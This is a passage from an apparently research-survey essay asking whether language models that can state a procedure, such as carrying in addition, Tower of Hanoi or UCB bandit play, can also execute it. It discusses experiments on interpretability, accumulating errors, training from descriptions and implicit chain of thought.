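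Their results would support separate mechanisms if reciting "carry the 1" were mostly a matter of retrieving stored text. Even then, explanation could not be assigned to the feed-forward layers and execution to attention. The networks wrote out every step of their searches, whereas silent addition has to produce its result without written steps, and the feed-forward layers do much of that computation. *Modular Arithmetic* located the circuits for individual digits of a sum in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B, in layers 15 to 24 for one set of problems. If explaining addition also depends on those layers, the two abilities are not separate at the level of layers, though they could still use different units within them.

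### Does a description reach the parts that execute?

If instruction and execution were as separate as Zhang suggests, we might expect telling a model what to do and showing it examples to use different parts of the model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 17 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. Some prompts described the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), and others only showed examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:").

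Researchers identified the words that each attention head's output made more likely, and found that for some heads these words described the task. After "The antonym of push is", for instance, one head's output corresponded to "opposite", which describes the task, rather than to the answer, "pull". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

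Yang and colleagues then tested whether the heads affected the model's answers. They recorded the heads' average activity on prompts that specified the task and copied it into prompts that didn't, such as "Japan:" alone. The model began to give the right kind of answer, whether the activity came from descriptions or from examples. Activity from a related task, naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect. Copying the heads' activity recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

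This makes a complete separation unlikely. A description in words and a set of examples can activate the same heads, and those heads help produce the answer. But Yang and colleagues report that Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions and examples produced another kind of task representation, called a function vector, with mostly different heads. The choice of heads also matters, because Yang and colleagues selected only heads whose output matched words for the task. Their criterion was lenient, requiring one matching word among the top ten on at least 10% of prompts.

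The tasks are also single lookups and not procedures with several steps. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied something with two steps, a rule in the prompt: "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat." The model has to test the number and then choose the word. To separate these steps, they combined the rule and its reverse with numbers above and below 5:

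| Rule in the prompt | Number | Greater than 5? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | Yes | Dog |
| Standard | 3 | No | Cat |
| Reversed | 8 | Yes | Cat |
| Reversed | 3 | No | Dog |

The numbers here are examples. The researchers ran the model on the first kind of prompt and copied in activity from one of the other kinds, one layer at a time. The reversed prompts show what the activity represents. If it represents the result of the test, copying it from the third row should leave the answer as "dog", because 8 is still greater than 5. If it represents the answer, copying it should change the answer to "cat".

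In Gemma-3-4B, activity from the third row changed the answer in 0% of cases at layer 22 and 99% at layer 23. Activity from the fourth row changed it nearly every time at layer 22 and never at layer 23. The model therefore represented the result of the test before it represented the word. In 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages, Thavarasa and Sukumar found a layer that met their strict criterion for isolating the test.

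The researchers didn't find a general mechanism for choosing the word. In all three models, a direction in the activity switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly but almost never switched "fox" and "owl". If they had tested only the first pair, they would have wrongly reported a general switch.

The experiment shows that a rule's condition takes effect at a particular place inside a network, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that instruction cannot guide execution. But each prompt also included eight worked examples, so the model may not have needed the written rule. Reading a rule is also different from giving an explanation. A simple extension would be to edit the network's internal result of the test and then ask the model whether the number was greater than 5. If the edit changed both this answer and the choice of word more than a control edit did, the model would be using the same internal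 result to act and to report.

### A decisive experiment on carrying

Addition is a good task for a decisive test because whether to carry is a yes-or-no result that affects both the sum and a correct explanation of how to get it. Researchers would need a network that can add without writing out the steps, can explain addition in words, and has an internal carry signal that they can switch on and off.

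The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Dalton could rarely switch a carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, perhaps because information about the carry is spread across many parts of the model or because he intervened in the wrong places. He also says that no earlier work on large language models had changed a digit, updated the resulting carry and left the rest of the calculation intact. The quickest approach may be to train a small network on sums and on text that includes explanations of addition, then check its carries as Quirke and colleagues did. The result would apply to larger models only if researchers could repeat it in them.

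One half of the experiment would test whether the network's account uses the result of its calculation. While the network adds 36 and 59, researchers would replace the activity that represents the carry with activity from 36 + 52, which has no carry. If the switch works, the answer changes from 95 to 85. They would then write either 95 or 85 into the text themselves, leave the altered activity where later forward passes can read it, and ask, "Did you carry a 1 into the tens?" As with the reversed rules, the possible sources of the reply would lead to different replies. The last three columns show the reply expected from each source.

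| Carry inside the network | Answer in the text | Uses the internal carry | Works back from the written answer | Works from 36 + 59 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | 85 | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | 95 | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | 85 | No | No | Yes |

As a control, the researchers would repeat the test with a switch fitted to scrambled carry labels, keeping both edits the same size. If the replies followed the internal carry only with the real switch, the model's account would be using the calculation.

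The other half would test whether explaining and executing need different parts of the network. Researchers would identify the parts that matter most for computing carries and those that matter most for explaining how to carry, then disable each set in turn.

| Parts disabled | If the mechanisms are separate | If they are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Those for computing carries | Sums with carries fail, but the explanation stays correct | Both fail |
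| Those for explaining carrying | The explanation fails, but sums stay correct | Both fail |

After every lesion, the network should still be able to do sums without carries and explain something unrelated, such as how to bake bread. If it can't, the researchers have damaged something more general, such as the ability to read digits or write sentences. They should also disable the carry circuit for sums in digits and test the network on sums in number words, to see how much two versions of the same task differ. Because of Plaut's warning about chosen lesions, they should report averages over several networks and compare them with the results of disabling random sets of parts.

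The results could well be mixed. Disabling the parts of the network that carry might leave its textbook explanation of carrying intact but make it unreliable about whether it carried in a particular sum. In that case, only its reports about its own calculations would depend on the parts that execute them. Atkinson and colleagues found partial overlap between choosing and reporting, which makes a mixed result more plausible than complete separation or complete sharing.

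## Why do models get wrong a procedure they can state correctly?

To compare 9.9 with 9.11, a person can line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. The ones are equal, and in the tenths 9 is more than 1, so 9.9 is larger. Suppose that a model states this rule correctly but then says that 9.11 is larger. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model may not have used the rule it stated. It might have gone by something simpler, such as 11 being more than 9.
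- It may have used a correct procedure but slipped at one step. Claude Sonnet 4's answer that 9.11 was larger by 0.21 might have come about this way. Subtracting 9.90 from 9.11 column by column gives 1 in the hundredths, 2 in the tenths after borrowing, and −1 in the ones. Dropping the −1 leaves 0.21.
- The form of the question may have led it to a different task. Among software versions, 9.11 does come after 9.9.

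Any of these explanations could account for a single wrong answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to check the stated rule first, then vary how many steps it takes to apply and how the model has to answer.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. For those concepts, they then tested whether the model could use what it had defined, in three tasks:

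- Classifying: decide whether an example fits the concept.
- Generating: write an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy.
- Editing: change or complete an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it seemed to recognise this when the researchers asked about them.

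| Task | Average share wrong | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generating | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The table shows the share of answers that were wrong. The paper instead reports an average of 0.55 for classifying, because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that a score of 1 corresponds to guessing. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

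### What a correct definition proves

We usually accept a correct definition as good evidence that a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues formalize the reason. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and their mistakes tend to be systematic. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it that way and write haikus with the same error.

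A few well-chosen questions can test whether a person understands a concept, because any interpretation people hold that matches the correct one on those questions matches it everywhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set of questions a keystone. If models can hold interpretations that no person holds, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still apply the concept incorrectly elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages with elaborate façades and nothing behind them.

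The logic is sound, and it is a good reason not to assume that an exam for people is also valid for models. It is less clear that a definition is a keystone for people. Ryle's chess pupil and the people taught about Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory could give correct answers without performing any better. A student may likewise define strict dominance correctly but fail to construct a game that has it.

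Mancoridis and colleagues reply to two objections of this kind. The first is that one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. In response, they simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples. The second objection is that people might fail the same tasks. They respond with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. These examples are persuasive for the rhymes, but they are weaker evidence than giving people the same tasks and comparing their scores.

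The formalism also counts a model as misunderstanding a concept if its answers differ from f* on even one example, so it can't separate misunderstandings from slips. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one line still knows what a haiku is. The failure rates therefore include both misunderstandings of a concept and mistakes in applying a concept the model understands.

A further test gives some evidence on whether models have conflicting notions of a concept or make a stable mistake about it. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result fitted the concept. The two responses were inconsistent in 32% of cases for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2% for DeepSeek-R1. (These are again half the published scores.) They conclude that models have conflicting notions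 of the same concept, which fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude. But Gemini misclassified 27% of the researchers' examples while its responses about its own were almost always consistent, which looks more like a stable mistake alongside a correct definition.

They also looked for contradictions in a wider range of subjects. When a model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade the answers in separate queries. To catch models that approve everything, they also had each model grade answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. In about 31% of cases, the model failed to endorse its original answer or endorsed an altered one. Claude, for instance, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then failed to endorse that answer.

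Procedure length is unlikely to explain every failure in these results, since many of the tasks need only a few steps. Some of the tasks, however, test whether a model can state a definition, which is different from stating a procedure. The definition of ABAB specifies which lines must rhyme but not how to find a rhyme, and a model's input tokens don't directly show how words sound. A model that defines ABAB correctly may therefore have no method for finding rhymes, and its failure would not be a failure to follow a procedure it had stated.

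### Calculating the best action and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had a model write out the procedure itself. They used a multi-armed bandit, a game with several buttons that each give random rewards around a different unknown average. The player tries to get the largest total reward in 50 presses. Pressing the button that has done best so far gives a reward now, but trying others may reveal a better one.

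A well-known algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound or UCB, gives each button a value and always presses the button with the highest:

value = average reward so far + √(2 × ln t / n)

Here t is the number of turns, and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The square root is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as n grows. An untried button has n = 0 and an infinite value, so the algorithm tries every button once before repeating any.

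Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to write down this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them, in 64 games of 50 turns. They counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button highest, even if the numbers were slightly off, and 87% met that standard. Yet after correct calculations, the model pressed the button with the highest value only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, but on either figure the model was about three times as likely to be greedy as to follow the algorithm. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, a term from earlier work.

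The greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some button is still untried. Once the model has tried them all, the greedy choice is the best button, and pressing it counted as correct. The 58% therefore measures one specific failure, which is failing to press an untried button. It also counts the same failure many times, because a model that passes over an untried button faces the same choice on the next turn. For both reasons, the 58% is not a general rate at which the model ignores its own calculations.

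In one transcript, the model failed at the comparison of values, a step of the written procedure. It had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated values of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and wrote that the other buttons had infinite values and that it would explore them later. (Both calculated values should have been about 1.6, but the untried buttons would still have had the highest.) It then wrote, incorrectly, that green had the highest value, and pressed green. Its action followed from this false comparison, rather than departing from a procedure it had completed correctly.

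Another result suggests the failure is limited to exploration. When the researchers made models try every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B played almost as well as the UCB algorithm. The model could choose sensibly among buttons it had information about.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding them for the payoffs that followed their written reasoning. Both models' total payoffs moved closer to the best possible. Before this training, the 2-billion model tried about 40% of the buttons when given ten. Training raised that share by 12 percentage points, and adding a reward for pressing new buttons raised it to about 70%. The researchers write in their abstract that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the 27-billion model and report the effects of training for the smaller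 two. Their results are good evidence that training makes models explore more, but indirect evidence about whether it makes them follow their own calculations more.

Training models on games played by an expert, the UCB algorithm, also worked well. The models did about as well as the algorithm, whether the training examples included its calculations or only its choices. A model can apparently learn to play like UCB without writing out any of the procedure.

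### Ten disks and 1,023 moves

In the bandit game, the procedure is short and the model breaks it at a recognisable point. The Tower of Hanoi requires a long series of easy steps. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short algorithm solves it for any number of disks n:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same algorithm.
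2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks onto it, again using this algorithm.

If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy fell as they added disks and eventually collapsed to near zero. When they put pseudocode for a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The researchers found this surprising because devising a solution should take much more work than following one.

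The result is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example, so its solution is probably in their training data. If so, the pseudocode gave them no new information, and both versions of the test measured how well they could execute the algorithm.

Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection with a less familiar puzzle. In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to change places by sliding forward into a gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour. Giving models an algorithm didn't help there either. But the pseudocode for this puzzle is a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution rather than carry out a known sequence of steps, so the Tower of Hanoi remains the better evidence.

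Small errors could explain much of the collapse in accuracy on longer puzzles. If a model gets each move right with probability q, and mistakes on different moves are independent, it gets all m moves right with probability qᵐ. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete that sequence without error with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

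| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

Even if a model's accuracy per move stays constant, its success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can drop suddenly, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. Eight disks take 255 moves, so that success rate corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, the chance of solving nine disks, which take 511 moves, is about 3%. Shojaee and colleagues made 25 attempts at each size, and at a 3% success rate, all 25 would fail about 43% of the time, so R1 may have been no worse at individual moves with nine disks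 than with eight.

Other details fit this explanation less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. If its accuracy per move were the same for every stack, the first error would tend to come at about the same move in both. A few cases like this could be chance, since the first error's position varies a lot, but a regular pattern would mean that individual moves get harder in a taller stack.

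Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from randomness in choosing tokens. When they removed that randomness by setting R1's temperature to zero, the model failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. Errors can therefore accumulate without it, and a model that makes a mistake at temperature zero will tend to repeat it.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Some critics blamed the test. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), Lawsen argued that a full Tower of Hanoi solution for many disks approaches the longest output a model can produce, so the model gives up even though it understands the method.

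In Shojaee and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi tests, models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first hundred or so moves with ten. They still had plenty of room left for output at that point, which is good evidence that a lack of room did not cause the errors.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection that models fail because of the output limit. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, and they conclude that the difficulty lies in the complexity of the puzzle, not the length of the output. The experiment is evidence against the output limit as the cause, but splitting a solution into short requests doesn't reduce the number of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a model has about an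 8% chance of getting all 255 moves for eight disks right, whether it gives them in one answer or fifty, so the result is also what accumulating errors would produce.

Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns. The pair began to struggle at four disks, which need only 15 moves. In most failures they broke no rules but moved disks back and forth without making progress. Small slips in following a plan wouldn't produce that pattern, so the two copies seem to have had no stable plan.

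Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, cite another finding from Lawsen's reply, that the same models could write a Python function that prints the whole solution. Such a program is a general explanation of the procedure in a language that a computer can run, and the computer then executes it. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can state the procedure exactly, which makes their own failure to execute it a clearer case of the gap between explaining and executing. Critics can instead take it as proof that the models understand the puzzle and that the required format was at fault.

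The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the original tests included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

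Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the larger River Crossing cases. They point out that the models mostly failed once there were three pairs, a case that takes 11 moves. Accumulated errors can hardly explain that, because a model needs only 76% accuracy per move to complete 11 moves 5% of the time, and R1 reached 99.3% on the Tower of Hanoi. However, the prompt gave no procedure for River Crossing, so the models may have failed to find a solution rather than to execute one. The number of moves evidently predicts difficulty only within a puzzle, where each move is about as hard as the last.

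### One move at a time

Pushkin and Abbé tried to isolate execution by putting the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt and asking the model to write both its next move and the resulting position. This separates errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the position. For example, a model can choose the right checker but write out the board with that checker still in its old place. It has followed the strategy in choosing the move, but its next move starts from a false position.

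Pushkin and Abbé compared three ways of running a puzzle: writing the whole solution in one answer, writing as many moves as the model chose before restarting from the latest position, and making a separate request for every move. Separate requests, in which the model saw the strategy and the current position but none of its earlier reasoning, generally worked best. They mention a proposal by Sinha and colleagues (2025) that mistakes left in a model's context make further mistakes more likely, which would help explain this result. If so, the errors aren't independent, and a long answer will fail more often than qᵐ predicts.

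Pushkin and Abbé isolated single moves and measured the error rate for each one. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to twelve disks. On Checker Jumping, it was near zero for most moves but above 50% for a few, once there were twelve or more checkers of each colour.

A model is less likely to complete a long procedure when its errors are concentrated on a few hard moves than when the same number are spread evenly. The checker-jumping puzzle with twelve checkers on each side takes 168 moves. Suppose a model gets 167 of them right 99.9% of the time and always gets the other one wrong, so it never solves the puzzle. Its average accuracy is 99.3%, and a model with that accuracy on every move would solve the puzzle 31% of the time.

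The difference also determines whether repetition helps. One method asks for the same move again and again until one answer is three votes ahead. If the model is right with probability p and its wrong answers all agree, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³).

For p = 0.92, this is 99.9%. For p = 0.4, it is only 23%, so voting makes the model less likely to get a hard move right. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues (2025) with a breakthrough on the Tower of Hanoi using separate requests and this kind of voting, and the formula explains why the method suits that puzzle. With o4-mini on Checker Jumping, voting raised the success rate from 14% to 76% with eleven checkers a side, but only from 0% to 16% with twelve.

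Pushkin and Abbé's own method, also called LEAD, looks further ahead when the model's answers disagree. It first collects as many independent answers for the next move as there are checkers on each side, and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes eight-move sequences from the current position and from the one before, and LEAD discards any that conflict with the moves already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the disputed move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three. With o4-mini, LEAD solved all the puzzles with eleven checkers a side, 56% with twelve and 76% with thirteen. With GPT-5.2, it solved 80% with seventeen, which takes 323 moves.

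LEAD can't correct a mistake that every first answer shares. If o4-mini made the same wrong move 90% of the time, all twelve first answers would contain it about 28% of the time, and LEAD would then accept the move without looking ahead.

Different models fail on different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which moves are hard. Where the answer starts also matters. GPT-5.2 got some moves right when its answer started from an earlier position, but got the same moves wrong when its answer started with them. How it applied the strategy therefore depended on the text it had just written. The prompt contained the same strategy each time, so the model probably wasn't missing knowledge.

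### Which explanation fits which failure

The three explanations of the decimal mistake make different predictions about these longer tests.

| Explanation | Single steps | Longer tasks | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated rule doesn't guide execution | Often wrong | Wrong from early on | Practice at the task, more than hearing the rule again |
| Small errors accumulate | Nearly always right | Success falls roughly as qᵐ | Checking or repeating each step |
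| The test format gets in the way | Right in a suitable format | Wrong once the format reaches its limit | The same task in another format |

Accumulated errors best explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Models get most single moves right, voting on each move helps, and success falls with length roughly as qᵐ, where q is the accuracy per move and m is the number of moves. The test format fully explains the failures on impossible River Crossing puzzles, but not those on the Tower of Hanoi, which persisted when the answers were short.

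Gemma's tendency not to press new buttons is closer to a case where a stated rule doesn't guide execution. The model wrote the rule down and applied most of it, but broke it in the same way turn after turn. Training on the game made smaller models explore more. Models also repeat errors on the hard moves in Checker Jumping, but looking ahead can correct those errors without any training. In both cases, the stated procedure may well guide most steps and fail at particular ones. If a network's architecture kept instruction and execution apart, as Zhang claims, we would expect a more general failure.

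A model that makes correct moves in a puzzle may have learned them from solved examples, and might make the same moves without being told the strategy. To test this, researchers could number the disks in the Tower of Hanoi backwards, so that disk 1 is the largest, and change the stated rules and algorithm to match. The puzzle would need as many moves as before, so a model that followed the instructions should be about as accurate per move. If it relied on examples with the usual numbering, it should make many more errors, often moves that would have been correct with the old numbers.

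## Does learning a description of a procedure teach a network to run it?

In the Tower of Hanoi and bandit experiments, the models had the procedure in context while they acted, either in the prompt or in text they had generated. A stricter test puts a description of the procedure in the training data and leaves it out of the prompt. If stating a procedure and executing it were fully separate, this training would improve a network's descriptions of the procedure but not its execution. A change in execution would rule out full separation, but it wouldn't show that one mechanism does both, because the network might recall the description and follow it using a general ability to follow instructions.

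### Seven invented chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies. One of them, Pangolin, answers in German. The researchers then named a chatbot, asked a question and checked whether the model answered as that chatbot would. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

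After training on 300 repetitions of each description, the model behaved correctly in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it reached 17%. In a harder test, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents. The best model scored 9%.

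Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked in new ways, but larger models were better at acting on them. This looks like a gap between recalling a description and following it, though the smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt.

A weak effect on behaviour can still matter in later training. Berglund and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B for film reviews in a prompt that mentioned Pangolin, and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

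reward = how positive the review is (0 to 1) + 10 if it is in German

A model that had been trained on descriptions of Pangolin was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 steps of training with a bonus for German. A model trained without the descriptions never learned to earn the bonus. The descriptions presumably made German replies just common enough for the reward to reinforce them.

These results rule out a full separation between explaining a procedure and executing it. However, the model already knew German, so it only learned when to use that skill and did not learn a new procedure.

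### Programs known only from their source code

*Programming by Backprop* tests models on procedures they can't have practised. One experiment used randomly generated arithmetic programs with made-up names. For example, a program called Blaankle doubles a number and returns the absolute value of the result, so it turns −7 into 14. In the staged training, the model first saw the code of 100 programs along with solved problems, then only the code of 100 others. The test gave the model only the name of a program from the second group and an input.

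Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters could all run some of the programs, and larger models did better. Writing out the steps made them more reliable. Without doing so, the smallest model could do little or nothing, but the other two sometimes gave the right output immediately, which requires executing several lines of code inside forward passes. Their accuracy fell more steeply with program length when they wrote no steps. The Llama models needed to write out their work to run two separately learned programs in sequence. GPT-4o had some success without doing so, although the researchers couldn't rule out hidden extra computation in OpenAI's service.

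When the researchers replaced each program's code with an equivalent description in English, the 8-billion-parameter model became much worse at running the programs. They suggest that the explicit structure of code makes a procedure easier to learn, but acknowledge that the cause may instead be an emphasis on code in the model's earlier training. Larger models learned better from prose, so the difference may shrink. For now, a weaker form of Anthropic's conjecture could still be true, because most human explanations of addition are in prose.

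The order of training also mattered. When the model read all the code before it practised running some of the programs, supervised training on worked solutions mostly failed to carry over to the other programs. Reinforcement learning carried over much better, and the smallest model trained this way outperformed the largest one trained on worked solutions.

In another experiment, GPT-4o practised running ordinary programs and then read the code for three invented ciphers. It could not use these ciphers before training, but afterwards it encrypted text with reasonable accuracy. The researchers also trained it on worked examples of encryption in which most of the shifts (the numbers that set how far each letter moves) were close to 13. The examples gave higher peak accuracy, but reading the code gave more even accuracy across shifts, because the code covers every shift equally while the examples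 mainly taught the shifts they included.

So a network can learn to execute a procedure from a description, at least if it has practised executing others and, as Ryle's regress argument would suggest, already knows the basic operations. The experiments don't show whether training turned each program into a new procedure, as practice does in Anderson's theory, or whether the network recalls the code and interprets it each time. If the network still ran Blaankle correctly after researchers removed its ability to recite the code, it would be more likely that training had created a new procedure.

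*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that training on invented algorithms in Python alone also helped with programming languages left out of that training. This is good evidence that the models learned an abstract representation of the algorithm, not just the wording of the code. It is weaker evidence about whether they can execute the algorithm, because writing a procedure in a second language is still a way of stating it.

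### Which documents help a model calculate

The experiments so far added descriptions to models that had already finished pretraining. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead estimated which pretraining documents had shaped a model's answers. Retraining a model without each document would be far too expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

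influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L is its loss on the document, and f is the log-probability of its answer. The gradients ∇L and ∇f show how small changes in the weights affect L and f, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would move if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this by ∇f estimates how much more or less likely the answer would become.

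The researchers scored the influence of 5 million documents on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The 500 most influential documents for a factual question included its answer for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in those documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Documents that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others that needed the same method with different numbers.

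For questions about the slope of a line, the influential documents often gave the method, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), as a formula or as code. At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A person could learn to explain slopes from the same documents, so this is evidence against the claim that networks learn to explain procedures and to execute them from entirely different material.

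The study by Ruis and colleagues is weaker evidence about calculation without written steps. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured each document's influence on the whole text, so a document could score highly by making the wording of a solution more likely. They found that some of the correlation between questions came from how the steps were formatted, though most came from the method. Many influential documents also contained worked examples of similar sums with other numbers, and the study can't separate their effect from that of general descriptions. Repeating it on answers given without steps would be more informative about a case like 36 + 59.

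Influence scores are also only estimates, and the researchers looked at a small sample of the pretraining data. Experiments that change the training data avoid these problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short early phase of training on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improved later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of procedural data improve different algorithmic skills. The data in both papers consists of examples of procedures being carried out, without explanations. Networks can evidently learn about executing procedures from examples as well as descriptions.

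### Taking the written steps away

Developers can also start from written execution and make it silent. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write out the steps of a multiplication. For 12 × 34, these are 48 + 360, followed by the answer, 408. They then removed the first token of the working and continued training, removed the next, and so on until only the question and the answer remained. With s of the m tokens removed, the loss is

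−log P(remaining steps s + 1 to m, then the answer | question).

Each removal makes the loss jump. To make the jumps smaller, the researchers occasionally removed a few extra tokens early, so that the model had some practice at the next stage.

| Model and task | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4-digit multiplication | 29% | 100% | 100% |
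| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, school word problems | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, school word problems | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, school word problems | 38% | 51% | 68% |

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced an earlier method, which trained a network to predict the internal activity of another network that wrote out its steps. With GPT-2 Small, this method reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication, compared with 95% for gradual removal. But gradual removal recovered less than half of the benefit of written steps for Mistral on word problems, and very little for Phi-3.

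These results show that human methods can help a network calculate silently when practice on answers alone fails. They don't show that a general explanation teaches silent calculation, because the written steps are examples of execution. Anthropic's conjecture assumes that a model gets no such help with mental arithmetic. Pretraining doesn't remove steps on a schedule, but Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning through Internalization* that training on a mixture of long and short workings could be enough without one. Ordinary text contains both, so some of this learning could happen in pretraining.

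### Is the silent computation still the written procedure?

A network that gives the right answers after losing its written steps may be performing the same steps internally or may have found another method. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer network that had learned four-digit multiplication by gradual removal, with 100% accuracy. Its training examples worked row by row, multiplying the first number by one digit of the second at a time and keeping a running total. The network seems to have regrouped the work by column:

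column total = products of all digit pairs that belong in the column + carry from the column to its right

For 12 × 34, the ones column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. No column total equals 48 or 360, the numbers in the written working.

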